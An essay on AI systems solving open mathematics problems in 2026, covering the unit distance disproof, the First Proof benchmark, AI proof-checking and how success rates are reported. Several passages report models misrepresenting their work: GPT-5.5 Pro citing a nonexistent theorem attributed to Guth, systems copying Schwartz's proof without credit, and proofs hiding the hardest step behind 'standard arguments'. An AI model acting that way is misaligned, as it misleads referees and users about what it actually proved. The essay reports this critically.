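In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model solved a much better-known problem. Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when n points are placed on a flat plane. He conjectured that this maximum grows barely faster than n, staying below n^(1+ε) for any ε greater than zero once n is large enough. The model disproved this by showing that, for some fixed δ greater than zero, there are arbitrarily large values of n for which some set of n points has at least n^(1+δ) such pairs.

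Erdős's best arrangement was a square grid. The squared distance between two grid points is a sum of two squares, and some numbers can be written as a sum of two squares in several ways (65 is 1 + 64 and also 16 + 49). If we pick a number that has many of these sums and rescale the grid so that its square root becomes distance 1, we get many unit distances, but not enough to disprove the conjecture.

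Mathematicians can treat the points of the grid as numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, explain how the model generalised this. It replaced these numbers with larger number systems, in which each number has not one position in the plane but f positions, one in each of f planes. The proof then goes roughly as follows:

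1. Find many numbers that lie at distance exactly 1 from zero in all f planes.
2. Take a lattice of numbers, which is like a grid in many dimensions, and keep those within a fixed distance of zero in every plane.
3. Add a number from step 1 to a number from step 2. The sum is often another number in the collection, and the two are then one unit apart in every plane.
4. Keep only the positions in one plane. This leaves a flat set of points with all those unit distances intact.
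5. Let f grow without limit. The numbers in step 1 have to multiply fast enough to outweigh the thinning of the lattice. A method that Golod and Shafarevich published in 1964, for building endless towers of number systems, makes this possible.

Any exponent above 1 is enough to refute Erdős's conjecture, and the gain was tiny at first. In the simplified version by Alon and colleagues, the exponent is about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote that version, then produced a better bound in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026). *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (Senger, 2026) gives the exponent of Sawin's bound as 1.014114.

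Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, would have recommended the paper to the Annals of Mathematics, a leading journal, without hesitation if a human had written it. Litt called the result the first by an autonomous AI that was exciting in itself and not just as a sign of things to come.

### Does AI only combine known techniques?

In January 2026, Bloom said in The Star's *Does AI create new ideas, or just repeat old ones?* (2026) that there was still no evidence of AI generating ideas that humans couldn't. The unit distance result changed this view less than one might expect. In July, Epoch AI still held that even the most impressive AI results had applied known techniques, and Bloom wrote much the same in the benchmark's commentary. In August, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) divided AI's results into counterexamples and new applications of old methods.

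The unit distance proof fits that description fairly well. Alon and colleagues trace the towers, the counting argument and much else to earlier papers, and identify the growing number of dimensions as a new ingredient. Formal versions of the proof support their account. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes one that takes 14,831 lines of Lean and assumes only two results from earlier work, both about the theory of those towers.

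The new part may still have been hard. Sawin explains that the natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to fix one number system and take more and more points from it. Every system gives exactly Erdős's old bound, so nothing suggests that changing the system would help. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample using number systems and had thought of letting the dimensions grow, but found the idea too daunting. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the right experts would have found the counterexample in about the time they spent studying the AI's proof, if somebody had assembled them to look for one. This is plausible, but her scenario assumes a belief that Erdős was wrong and knowledge of which specialists to call, both of which people working on the problem lacked.

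To make the dispute more precise, Gowers proposes estimating a proof's difficulty from the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it, written as k answers to yes-or-no questions. Without the hints, the expert could try all 2ᵏ combinations, so the difficulty is roughly 2ᵏ + t, where t is the time needed to finish the proof with the hints. Ten answers give about a thousand combinations, and thirty give about a billion. The first hint here, "look for a counterexample", is a single answer, though it should count for more because almost everyone believed the conjecture. Gowers guesses that the full set is fairly short, and shorter than the set for the human proof that largely settled a related problem about distinct distances. Nobody has calculated these numbers, and Gowers calls the comparison wild speculation. Still, the approach treats originality as a matter of degree,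 which seems closer to how mathematicians judge one another than a strict division between new theory and old technique.

Arul Shankar read the same proof, along with the model's working, and concluded that AI can have original and ingenious ideas. The proof's method also passed Bloom's test, which is whether a method leads to the solution of other problems. According to The Decoder, people adapted it within a week to disprove another major conjecture. GPT-5.4 Pro had earlier solved Erdős problem 1196. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao said that its work revealed a previously undescribed link between the structure of whole numbers and the theory of random processes. Tao thought this link, too, could matter well beyond the original problem.

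The other half of the claim, that AI mostly finds counterexamples, is now out of date. In July Romik predicted that for at least a year AI's breakthrough proofs would be fairly short and mostly involve counterexamples and rare objects. In October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts only 78 counterexamples among them (21%). Many of the papers run to more than 100 pages, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). The results include a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis that still rules out infinitely many possible zeros. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich said in The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) that this proof would have earned a human an instant Fields Medal.

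It is harder to tell how much new theory these proofs contain. Roman Sauer recognised a favourite trick from his own papers in the solutions to two very different OpenAI problems, and called both solutions "deeply creative" (Proofs and Prompts, *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions*, 2026). In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that the papers contain clever new ideas that people have yet to understand.

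The Riemann proof doesn't settle the matter by itself. Tao had said in March that such a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas, and sceptics already accept that AI can find such connections. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean without a conventional paper, so mathematicians knew that it was correct before they knew how it worked. The number theorist Ana Caraiani calls it largely a victory for human mathematics because it rests on structures that people built, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times report. Her point is a reason to share the credit, but it doesn't show that the AI added nothing new, because human proofs also rest on inherited structures.

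Mathematicians can also use a result before anyone has worked out how original it is. In the same report, another number theorist, Dongryul Kim, said that OpenAI's October proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a Millennium Prize problem in geometry, had removed technical obstacles from Kim's research. Kim did not know whether anyone understood the proof yet.

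## How do mathematicians grade AI on problems whose answers are unpublished?

Epoch's verifiers can check a matrix or a polynomial, but mathematicians mostly write proofs, which usually need an expert reader. In February 2026 eleven mathematicians started First Proof, a project that tests AI on proofs from everyday research. It uses problems that mathematicians have solved in their own work but whose solutions they haven't yet published. We therefore know that a solution exists and that an AI system can't simply look it up.

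As an informal trial, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published a first batch of ten questions in *First Proof*. Most were lemmas (smaller results needed for a larger theorem), and all had proofs of roughly five pages or less. They released their own answers about a week later. They said the list was not a benchmark, because it was too short and had no grading scheme, and nobody verified how much human help the AI systems had. Together, the systems solved at least six of the ten, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department's *first proofs second batch of math problems test ai*, but some of the solutions were nearly impossible to vet. For the second batch, the organisers ran the systems themselves and recruited referees.

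### From research problem to grade

Problem 5 of the second batch came from Oleg Butkovsky, Jonathan Mattingly and Lorenzo Zambotti. They were studying an equation for a quantity that spreads along an interval, like heat along a rod, while random noise disturbs it at every point and moment. The equation also includes a push that acts only where the quantity is exactly zero. They asked whether the equation has at most one invariant measure, a probability distribution that stays the same as time passes. The push is too irregular for the standard methods, and the proof took them four to five weeks.

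Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, explain what happened to such a problem next:

1. The contributors wrote out a proof of at most eight pages, with a statement about its novelty, its strategy and how hard the problem had been. They agreed not to show the problem to any AI that would retain it, and not to work for AI companies from March to September.
2. In late April they tried the problem on versions of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a limit of 30 minutes.
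3. An outside expert refereed the human proof.
4. The organisers chose ten problems, balancing fields, locations and difficulty.
5. They ran four AI systems on servers they controlled. Each system had 24 hours for all ten problems, one attempt at each, and no human input.
6. They gave the solutions random animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, so that referees would not know which system had written them. Two or three specialists read each solution, and the editors turned their reports into one verdict.

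Referees gave each solution one of four verdicts: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. The first two counted as a pass. When referees were unsure whether an error was minor, the organisers asked them whether they would trust a mathematician in the field to fix it without anyone reviewing the correction. A correct and comprehensible solution could not fall below minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations.

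One system, ProofCouncil, passed Problem 5. It is a harness from a team based mainly at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, and it relies mostly on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. ProofCouncil used the stochastic sewing lemma to prove that the push changes the equation only slightly. A classical argument then gives the answer. The contributors had used the same lemma differently, and ProofCouncil's intermediate result was stronger than theirs. All three referees rated the solution essentially flawless.

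GPT-5.5 Pro on its own also produced what it presented as a complete proof. But it cited a result that holds for almost every starting state as if it held for every one, and closing that gap was the main difficulty of the problem. The referees all rejected the solution and noted that a non-expert would have trouble finding the error.

### Results of the second batch

Thirty referees graded 39 solutions instead of 40, because errors in OpenAI's service stopped ProofCouncil from answering Problem 6. The other two systems were Moonshot, a UCLA harness that uses GPT-5.5 Pro, and Momus, a Princeton harness that uses Gemini 3.1 Pro.

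| Problem | ProofCouncil | Moonshot | GPT-5.5 Pro | Momus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computability theory | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 2. Discrete geometry | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 3. Discrete probability | Minor | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 4. Metric geometry | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 5. Stochastic equations | Flawless | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 6. Lattice theory | No answer | Flawless | Flawless | Reject |
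| 7. Combinatorial topology | Flawless | Minor | Flawless | Minor |
| 8. Matroids | Reject | Major | Reject | Reject |
| 9. Algebraic combinatorics | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 10. Von Neumann algebras | Major | Reject | Major | Reject |
| Passes | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Cost | $3,186 | $4,799 | $117 | $1,014 |

Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade.

No system solved Problem 4, from Larry Guth. It concerns maps from one four-dimensional box onto another that do not enlarge the area of any surface. The task was to prove that if the first box is much thinner than the second, such a map can exist only if the first box is large enough in one of two other respects. ProofCouncil spent $951 on the problem, the most any system spent on a single problem. It found some of Guth's ideas but not the most original, and it made clear that its proof was incomplete. Moonshot proved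 a weaker theorem, and Momus wrote two false inequalities on the first page. GPT-5.5 Pro quoted a theorem that was essentially the one it had to prove, attributed it to an earlier paper by Guth that contains no such statement, and deduced the answer from it.

The time a problem takes people is a poor guide to whether AI can solve it. Guth needed about two weeks for Problem 4, working on it a third of the time. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy spent four or five months on the research that led to Problem 6, including work on a larger conjecture, while GPT-5.5 Pro proved their lemma for $11.

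An answer can pass without fully solving the problem. Problem 3 asks for which values of a probability p a certain inequality always holds, and nobody knows the complete answer. The contributors had proved the inequality for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶ by connecting it to a well-known conjecture. ProofCouncil didn't find this connection, but it proved the inequality for p = 1/k and, apparently for the first time, for p = 2/k when k is at least 6. The referees considered this correct and novel enough to pass.

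### Uncredited borrowing in Problem 2

In 2025 Richard Schwartz published a proof that a Möbius band made from a strip of paper must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. Problem 2 asks for the same bound when the band consists of triangles that may change shape. Schwartz's theorem doesn't cover that case, but its proof can be adapted. Schwartz predicted in the statement submitted with the problem that a good graduate student who knew the published proof could solve it fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might need years. Schwartz had worked on the original problem off and on for about four years.

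Three systems passed, all by adapting Schwartz's argument. ProofCouncil followed parts of Schwartz's paper line by line, with the same terminology and labels, and never cited it. Moonshot cited two much older works on the subject but not Schwartz's. GPT-5.5 Pro cited the paper, but only as background for a different part of the proof. Abouzaid and colleagues write that such copying would probably lead a journal to reject a human author's paper immediately. Under their rule about correct solutions, all three systems still received minor revisions.

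This affects what the pass shows about capability as well as who deserves credit. The systems identified the published proof in Schwartz's paper as relevant and adapted it to a new setting. That is useful in research, but much easier than finding the proof. Anyone who didn't know the paper could easily think that the AI had found the central argument itself. In the second half of its solution, ProofCouncil also added a construction from six triangles that surprised the referees.

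Referees had a similar difficulty with Problem 1, where they suspected that two systems had used a paper by the logician Turetsky without citing it, but could not be sure. Across the batch, they also saw solutions that explained routine steps in great detail but justified the hardest one only with a phrase like "standard arguments" or a reference that did not support it.

### The third batch

According to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), about 30 referees gave each solution in the October batch separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution. The ten problems were new, and the human proofs could now run to 12 pages. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the correctness scale as −1 to 1, with 0.5 or more counting as correct. An unanswered problem scored zero, so a system could score higher by not answering than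 by submitting a wrong solution.

ProofCouncil, now built mainly on GPT-6 Astra, solved nine problems, and Astra alone solved seven. MerLean, another academic harness, also used Astra but solved four, so a harness can do worse than the model it runs. Siege, an Anthropic harness that runs Claude Opus 5.5, solved three of the five problems it attempted and declined to answer the other five. The scoring rule was meant to encourage declining to answer, but the count of correct answers gives no credit for it. Humanize, which runs Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anyone can download, solved none.

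First Proof (2026) reported that each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. Scores for citations and exposition were lower. Only four of Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's, and a third of ProofCouncil's solutions received a negative average score for exposition. ProofCouncil solved two more problems than Astra, but its run cost $1,888, about 52 times Astra's $36.

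### What the scores can support

Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, point out that seven out of ten in the second batch is the combined result for all the systems. No single system passed more than six. The combined score cannot fall when another system is added, and it shows how many of the problems are within reach of some current AI. A mathematician deciding which system to use needs the individual scores. To get the combined result, the mathematician would have to run all four systems and work out which answers to believe, and 22 of the 39 answers did not pass.

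ProofCouncil's individual score has three versions. The referees passed its solutions to six of the ten problems. The organisers thought it would plausibly have solved Problem 6 without a technical fault, so Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* put the best result at "six or seven". *ProofCouncil* (2026), the team's own paper, leaves Problem 6 out of its analysis, giving a score of six out of nine. In October, First Proof said that ProofCouncil had improved by two problems to reach nine. It must have counted the earlier score as seven, because the improvement was three by the referees' verdicts alone.

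The selection of problems also affects the scores. None of the models in the April trials solved any of the ten problems that the organisers kept, so the second batch doesn't measure how often AI can prove a typical lemma. The trials removed only two candidates, both because the answer followed quickly from existing literature. Counting those two as solved would raise the combined score only slightly, from seven out of ten to nine out of twelve (75%). The original request to contributors may have mattered more, since it asked for problems that need a nonstandard insight. But the organisers also wanted short proofs, which probably made the problems easier than much of research.

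The trials put Momus at a disadvantage. It was built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had already failed on all ten problems. The other three systems used GPT-5.5 Pro, which the organisers had not tried because OpenAI did not offer it without retaining data. Faults also corrupted part of Momus's run. Its single pass is therefore weak evidence that the Princeton harness was badly designed.

Jiang and colleagues also warn against pooling the second and third batches, because both the problems and the marking rules changed. A rise from seven to ten in the number of problems solved by at least one system could reflect better AI, easier problems or a different standard of correctness. With only ten problems per batch, a system with a steady 60% chance on every problem would still score at least two higher on the next batch about a quarter of the time. OpenAI's entry went from five to seven, which would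 not be enough to establish that GPT-6 Astra is better at mathematics than GPT-5.5 Pro, although nobody doubts that it is.

### Conjectures and definitions

First Proof covers only the last stage of research, after someone has chosen the question and defined the terms. Abouzaid and colleagues give the example of Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, which was possible only because William Thurston had found a new way to think about geometric objects and Richard Hamilton had invented a process that gradually changes their shape. The organisers consider good conjectures, definitions and frameworks at least as important as proofs, but wrote in June that they had no concrete proposal for testing whether AI can produce them.

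Much of the work on a problem can come before the question is posed, as it did with Problem 7, which asks whether a space built from diagrams of crossing curves can always shrink continuously to a point. Its contributor, Sucharit Sarkar, said the novelty lay in the definition of the space. Once his team had the definition, they spent two or three hours trying to prove a related property, then found a counterexample almost at once. All four AI systems also found counterexamples, and this was the only problem that all four passed. But the question gave them the definition, so their success doesn't show whether they could have thought of it.

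Testing whether an AI can come up with useful definitions and ideas would be difficult even with willing referees. A proof is already correct or incorrect when someone submits it, but the value of a definition becomes clear when other mathematicians find that it helps them, so Thurston's and Hamilton's ideas would have been hard to grade in a two-day meeting.

### Can AI replace the referees?

According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford considered "how hard it is to check these solutions" one of the main findings of the second batch. If AI could do the checking, First Proof could use hundreds of problems instead of ten.

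Grading by AI looks feasible for competition problems. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) compared cheap AI judges with experts on 435 AI-written proofs and found substantial agreement, with kappas between 0.61 and 0.73. Kappa is the right measure because the experts passed only 94 of the proofs. A judge that failed every proof would have agreed with the experts 78% of the time but had a kappa of zero.

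Research proofs are longer, rely on published results that the judge must know or look up, and have no marking scheme. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), including Abouzaid, used the second batch's referee reports to build FirstProofGradingBench, a test for AI judges. It has 16 solutions on which the human referees agreed, 13 flawed and three correct, and experts marked 24 errors in them.

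Their method has a language model rewrite a proof as a series of short modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. The model then checks each module separately, assuming that the modules it depends on are correct, and a further step decides which objections matter. The procedure runs several times, and a proof passes only if every run accepts it, so extra runs catch more errors but also produce more false alarms. At any given false-alarm rate, this method caught more real errors than asking a model to judge the whole proof at once.

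That is good evidence that the method beats a simpler AI judge, but not that it can replace a referee. A judge that rejected all 16 solutions would be right about 13 (81%), and three correct proofs are far too few to show how often a judge would reject good work. The benchmark also leaves out solutions on which the referees disagreed, where a reliable second opinion would be most valuable. Human referees debated whether ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 8 needed major revisions or should be rejected, and spent a long time trying to fill its main gap themselves.

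AI checkers have had some success outside the benchmark. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that one called OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, all of which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the papers' main conclusions survived. In another case, OSVerify found a major error in a proof, and GPT-6 Pro repaired it. Three further reviews by OpenAI's tools found nothing wrong with the repaired proof, but OSVerify then found another error that broke it.

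These are selected cases without a count of false alarms or missed errors, but they suggest that AI is more useful for rejecting a proof than for approving one. When a checker points to a particular step, an expert can examine that step and settle the matter. A review that finds no errors is weak evidence that a proof is correct, since three such reviews missed the flaw in a broken proof. For now, AI can probably save referees time on bad solutions, but they still need to read good ones in full.

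Some automated grading does not involve reading the proof. *Continual Graph Memory* describes another harness that its developers ran on the third batch, using a second language model to compare the harness's results with the published answers. According to the paper, these grades compare statements and do not review proofs. A match is some evidence when the question is open-ended, but none when the question already contains the statement to prove, as Guth's did.

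A formal proof checked by computer would be much stronger evidence. But as Jiang and colleagues note, the check does not establish that the formal statement matches the original question or that the result is new. A formal version of ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 2 could confirm that the solution is correct, but somebody would still have to notice that the argument came from Schwartz.

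## How many problems were tried for each one solved?

First Proof gave every system the same ten problems and published the failures along with the passes. A company that announces mathematical discoveries can leave the failures out. Its readers then don't know how many problems or attempts the successes came from.

For some purposes, the number of problems tried doesn't matter. One correct proof shows that a system can find such a proof under at least one set of conditions, and Epoch AI describes the unit distance result and others like it as an existence proof. A mathematician who only wants the theorem needn't care how many other problems the system failed to solve. But a mathematician with a new problem should expect much more from a system that solved ten of 12 problems than from one that solved ten of 10,000, even though both records are equally good existence proofs.

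### Ten problems in August

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI released solutions to ten problems that, by its account, had gone at least a decade without progress on the main result. They include new limits on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space and a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns groups and the algebras built from them. An internal version of the model Astra found the arguments, and people wrote them up with its help. The model then turned each argument into a formal proof in Lean, so all ten results are proved.

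OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the total cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000, or about $200 each, at the public price of its Sol model. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) took the $2,000 to be the cost of each problem, but he also noticed that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent money on without solving them.

OpenAI called the ten solved problems "a selection" and didn't say what it had selected them from. According to the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success and had spent little on each. The only number in circulation was a rumour that OpenAI had tried "something like 500 problems", which the pseudonymous mathematician and blogger Persiflage (2026) repeated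 in *OpenAI, updated*. Persiflage didn't know how close the source was to the company but thought the figure was in the expected range.

If the rumour is right, the success rate was 2%. If each failure also cost as much as each success, the total was $100,000, or $10,000 per solution instead of $200. These figures could also be too pessimistic, because a success rate requires a complete count of successes as well as failures, and a commenter on the same post had heard that OpenAI was holding back plenty of other results.

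### Four thousand problems in October

The next large release included the number of problems tried. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model, and on 6 October it published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that a family can contain a main result and its consequences, companion arguments or alternative proofs. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives a success rate of about 9%.

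That figure treats every family as a solved problem. But according to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI claimed full solutions for only 63% of the 372, and solutions to special cases for another 27%. Hindustan Times reported that 127 of the 372 (34%) came with formal proofs. The same 4,000 problems therefore give at least three rates:

| What counts as a success | Number | Share of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
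| Any published family of results | 372 | 9.3% |
| A claimed full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
| A result with a formal proof | 127 | 3.2% |

The last row is a minimum, because a proof can be correct before anyone formalises it. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues put the share with complete formal proofs higher, at 42%, or about 156 results. OpenAI had promised to add more formal proofs as it obtained them, which may explain the increase.

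The first row may understate how much the model solved. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough, so correct solutions to minor problems may be missing. Leech and colleagues report that the release included apparent proofs for 90 problems on an AI-made list of the 500 most important in mathematics. If OpenAI tried all 500, it succeeded on 18% of them, twice its overall rate, and if it tried fewer, the rate was higher still. The most important problems are unlikely to be the easiest, so their success rate may be higher because OpenAI left out solutions to less important ones.

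OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive public service. As in August, this average covers only the results, so it doesn't include time spent on the failures. If each of the 4,000 problems took three hours, the total was 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each published family.

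OpenAI said that most results followed one fixed procedure, but named the work on the Riemann zeta function and the special case of the Hodge conjecture as exceptions. These two results are among the most famous, but they don't belong in the 9% average and aren't evidence of what the model can do in three hours. Removing them hardly changes the average.

### What OpenAI left out about the failures

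OpenAI didn't say which of the 4,000 problems the model failed to solve. Without that list, outsiders can't tell whether the model does better in combinatorics than in geometry, or whether it is less likely to solve older and better-known problems. They also can't count how many of the failed problems a later model solves, which would be one of the cleanest available measures of progress.

The missing list also makes it hard to compare OpenAI's figures with each other. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a success rate of 45%. The fall from 45% to 9% could mean that the second set of problems was harder, but readers would need both lists to check.

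Other details were scarce too. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, but OpenAI didn't release the computing time for each problem. Leech and colleagues found prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. One instruction to the model, quoted by thezvi, was that even if a problem was open, "the intention is that you should resolve it and present a full solution".

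An instruction like that may well encourage a model to keep going when it would otherwise give up, but it may also encourage the model to present a faulty proof as a finished one. The number of problems tried therefore affects how far we should trust the successes. Suppose that 1% of the model's failures looked enough like proofs to get through OpenAI's checks. With more than 3,600 failures, the release would contain about 37 false results, all among the 245 that had no formal proof at first. About 15% of those 245 would be wrong, even though the checks caught 99% of failures. The 1% is invented, and we would need to examine the failures to find the real figure. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

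### A random sample of conjectures

In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) chose their problems at random before running any model, so that failures would be counted along with successes. They built a dataset called OpenConjecture from mathematics preprints, most of them posted since February 2026. They used language models to remove conjectures that seemed to be settled already or that the papers mentioned only as background, which left 1,924. They then drew 200 papers at random and took one conjecture from each, so that papers with many conjectures did not have more influence on the results.

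Each conjecture went through up to three passes. In the first, GPT-5.6 Sol received the whole paper, could search the web, and had to answer with a proof, a counterexample or a verdict of "unresolved", which the prompt described as an acceptable outcome. A stronger version of the model then tried the unresolved conjectures. It received the first attempt and the relevant definitions but could not search the web. The conjectures still unresolved went to GPT-6 Astra Pro, which also received both earlier attempts.

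| Pass | Conjectures tried | Counterexamples | Proofs | Share answered | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 49 | 33 | 41% | $0.97 |
| 2. GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 15 | 11 | 22% | $0.41 |
| 3. GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 6 | 11 | 18% | $1.71 |
| All passes | 200 | 70 | 55 | 62.5% | |

A fresh copy of the model that produced each answer then reviewed it, and 105 of the 125 answers (84%) passed. That is just over half of the 200 conjectures.

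No experts checked these answers. Jenne and colleagues looked through the AI reviews for obvious problems but did not referee the mathematics. They note that a model and its copy may make the same mistakes, and they warn readers not to treat the numbers as rates of newly solved problems. The warning seems right, because First Proof's specialists rejected one polished proof whose error a non-expert would have struggled to find.

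Some of the proofs also weren't needed. The filters had missed nine conjectures that somebody had already settled in a revised or later preprint, although the model gave its own argument for three of them. Other proofs followed almost immediately from known results.

### Conjectures refuted only as worded

Suppose someone writes Goldbach's conjecture as "every even number is the sum of two primes". The sentence is false, because 2 is even and the smallest sum of two primes is 4. The writer forgot to say "greater than 2", and anyone who points this out has corrected the sentence without learning anything about the conjecture.

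Many of the counterexamples in OpenConjecture may depend on imprecise wording in the conjectures. For one conjecture in number theory, the counterexample was the trivial group, which has a single element. For another conjecture, it was a graph with a single point, which the model itself labelled a "literal counterexample". In several answers, the model also suggested an amendment that would rule out the counterexample, and the amended conjecture was probably what its authors had meant. The prompt had asked the model to read each conjecture in the spirit its authors intended. An AI reviewer judged that imprecise wording explained a significant portion of the counterexamples from the first two passes, though Jenne and colleagues give no percentage in their text.

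They also asked the reviewer how original each counterexample was. About 60% of those that survived review in the first two passes, covering roughly 30 of the 200 conjectures, were "off-the-shelf", meaning that a specialist would have had them on a standard list of things to try. The rest were standard variations of these. In the third pass, five of the six counterexamples needed a less obvious choice.

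A refutation by an off-the-shelf example can still be valid, but it may reflect how little the conjecture had been tested as much as the AI's ability. Mathematicians publish some conjectures after years of failed attempts to settle them and others after hardly trying. A model that checks the standard examples for a dollar is useful. But if the goal is to measure the ability to settle questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to answer, neither these cases nor the badly worded ones belong in the numerator.

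Editing problem statements beforehand can remove some of the ambiguity. Quanta Magazine reports that Paul Erdős sometimes stated problems ambiguously, and that Thomas Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each one for the online list of Erdős problems. Doing the same for thousands of conjectures from recent papers would take experts a great deal of time. Jenne and colleagues tried having a model extract the context each conjecture relied on, but an AI reviewer often found that context insufficient.

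### Why the two rates can't be compared

Public models costing a dollar or two per attempt answered more than half of their problems, while OpenAI's unreleased model answered 9%. These figures don't show that the public models are better at mathematics.

The rates differ mainly because the problems were different. OpenAI's release concerned long-standing questions, whereas most of the conjectures in OpenConjecture were a few months old, and perhaps no one had seriously attempted some of them. OpenAI's model mostly had one prompt and about three hours of computing per result, while a hard conjecture in the other study got three cheap attempts, each building on the last. More than a third of OpenAI's published results soon had formal proofs, while Jenne and colleagues had only an AI review. The counting rules also made the rates differ, since OpenAI left out results it considered insignificant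 and OpenConjecture included a graph with one point.

Similar success rates can mean different things. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solved nine of 353 open Erdős problems (2.5%), according to The Indian Express' *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use*. GPT-6 Astra had a similar rate on FrontierMath Erdős, solving two out of 68, but Bloom helped choose those 68 problems for their importance. Epoch AI reports Bloom's rough estimate that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of that calibre by August 2026. Two successes on that list are probably worth more than two on the longer one.

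### What repeated attempts do to a rate

A rate also depends on how many times the system tries each problem. Suppose it has probability p of solving a problem on any one attempt, and that the attempts are independent, so that the result of one doesn't alter the chances of the next. The probability of failing once is 1 − p, and the probability of failing n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. The probability of at least one success is therefore

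1 − (1 − p)^n

If a system has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, ten attempts give a 10% chance of a solution, 100 attempts give 63%, and 500 give more than 99%. A company that ran the system 500 times could truthfully report that it had solved the problem, even though a mathematician who bought a single run would almost certainly get no solution.

The formula works for a single problem but is unreliable when p is an average over many. Suppose a system's average success rate per attempt is 10% across 100 problems. If it has a 10% chance on each problem, ten attempts at each should solve about 65 of them. If it always solves ten of the problems and never solves the other 90, ten attempts at each will still solve only ten. A single run would score about ten out of 100 either way, so that score can't distinguish the two cases.

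Real sets of problems lie somewhere in between, and OpenConjecture gives some idea of where. The first pass answered 41% of the conjectures. Three independent passes at that rate would have answered 79%, but the three actual passes answered 62.5%, even though the later ones used stronger models and could read the earlier attempts. The later passes also lacked web search, which may have lowered the total a little, but the main reason is probably that the first pass had already answered the easy conjectures.

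The same caution applies to OpenAI's 4,000 problems. Putting 9.3% into the formula gives 62% solved after ten runs, or nearly 2,500 problems. There is no good reason to expect this, because some of the problems may be far beyond the model, and an error such as misreading a definition is likely to recur from one run to the next. OpenAI could check by running the model again on the problems it failed, and could publish how many it then solved.

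Attempts are also not independent when later ones can use earlier ones. In OpenConjecture, seven of the 11 proofs from the third pass built on work from the first two. Earlier work can also mislead. In one case, according to the third model's output, an inequality central to the second attempt was false. The three passes are better described as one long attempt by several models than as three independent attempts.

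### What a report has to disclose

A week before OpenAI's October release, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent panel of mathematicians, published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a set of recommendations based on more than 600 replies from the mathematical community. It asks companies to give the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost for each result. It also asks companies that release many results at once to explain how they chose the problems and to report how many others of comparable difficulty the model failed to solve.

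OpenAI said it had drawn on this advice. It published the total number of problems, the average computing time and ten summaries of the model's reasoning, but not the model's name or the failed problems. The total alone doesn't meet the group's request, which specified problems of "comparable difficulty". Without that condition, a company could get almost any success rate it wanted by adding hopeless problems to lower it or easy ones to raise it.

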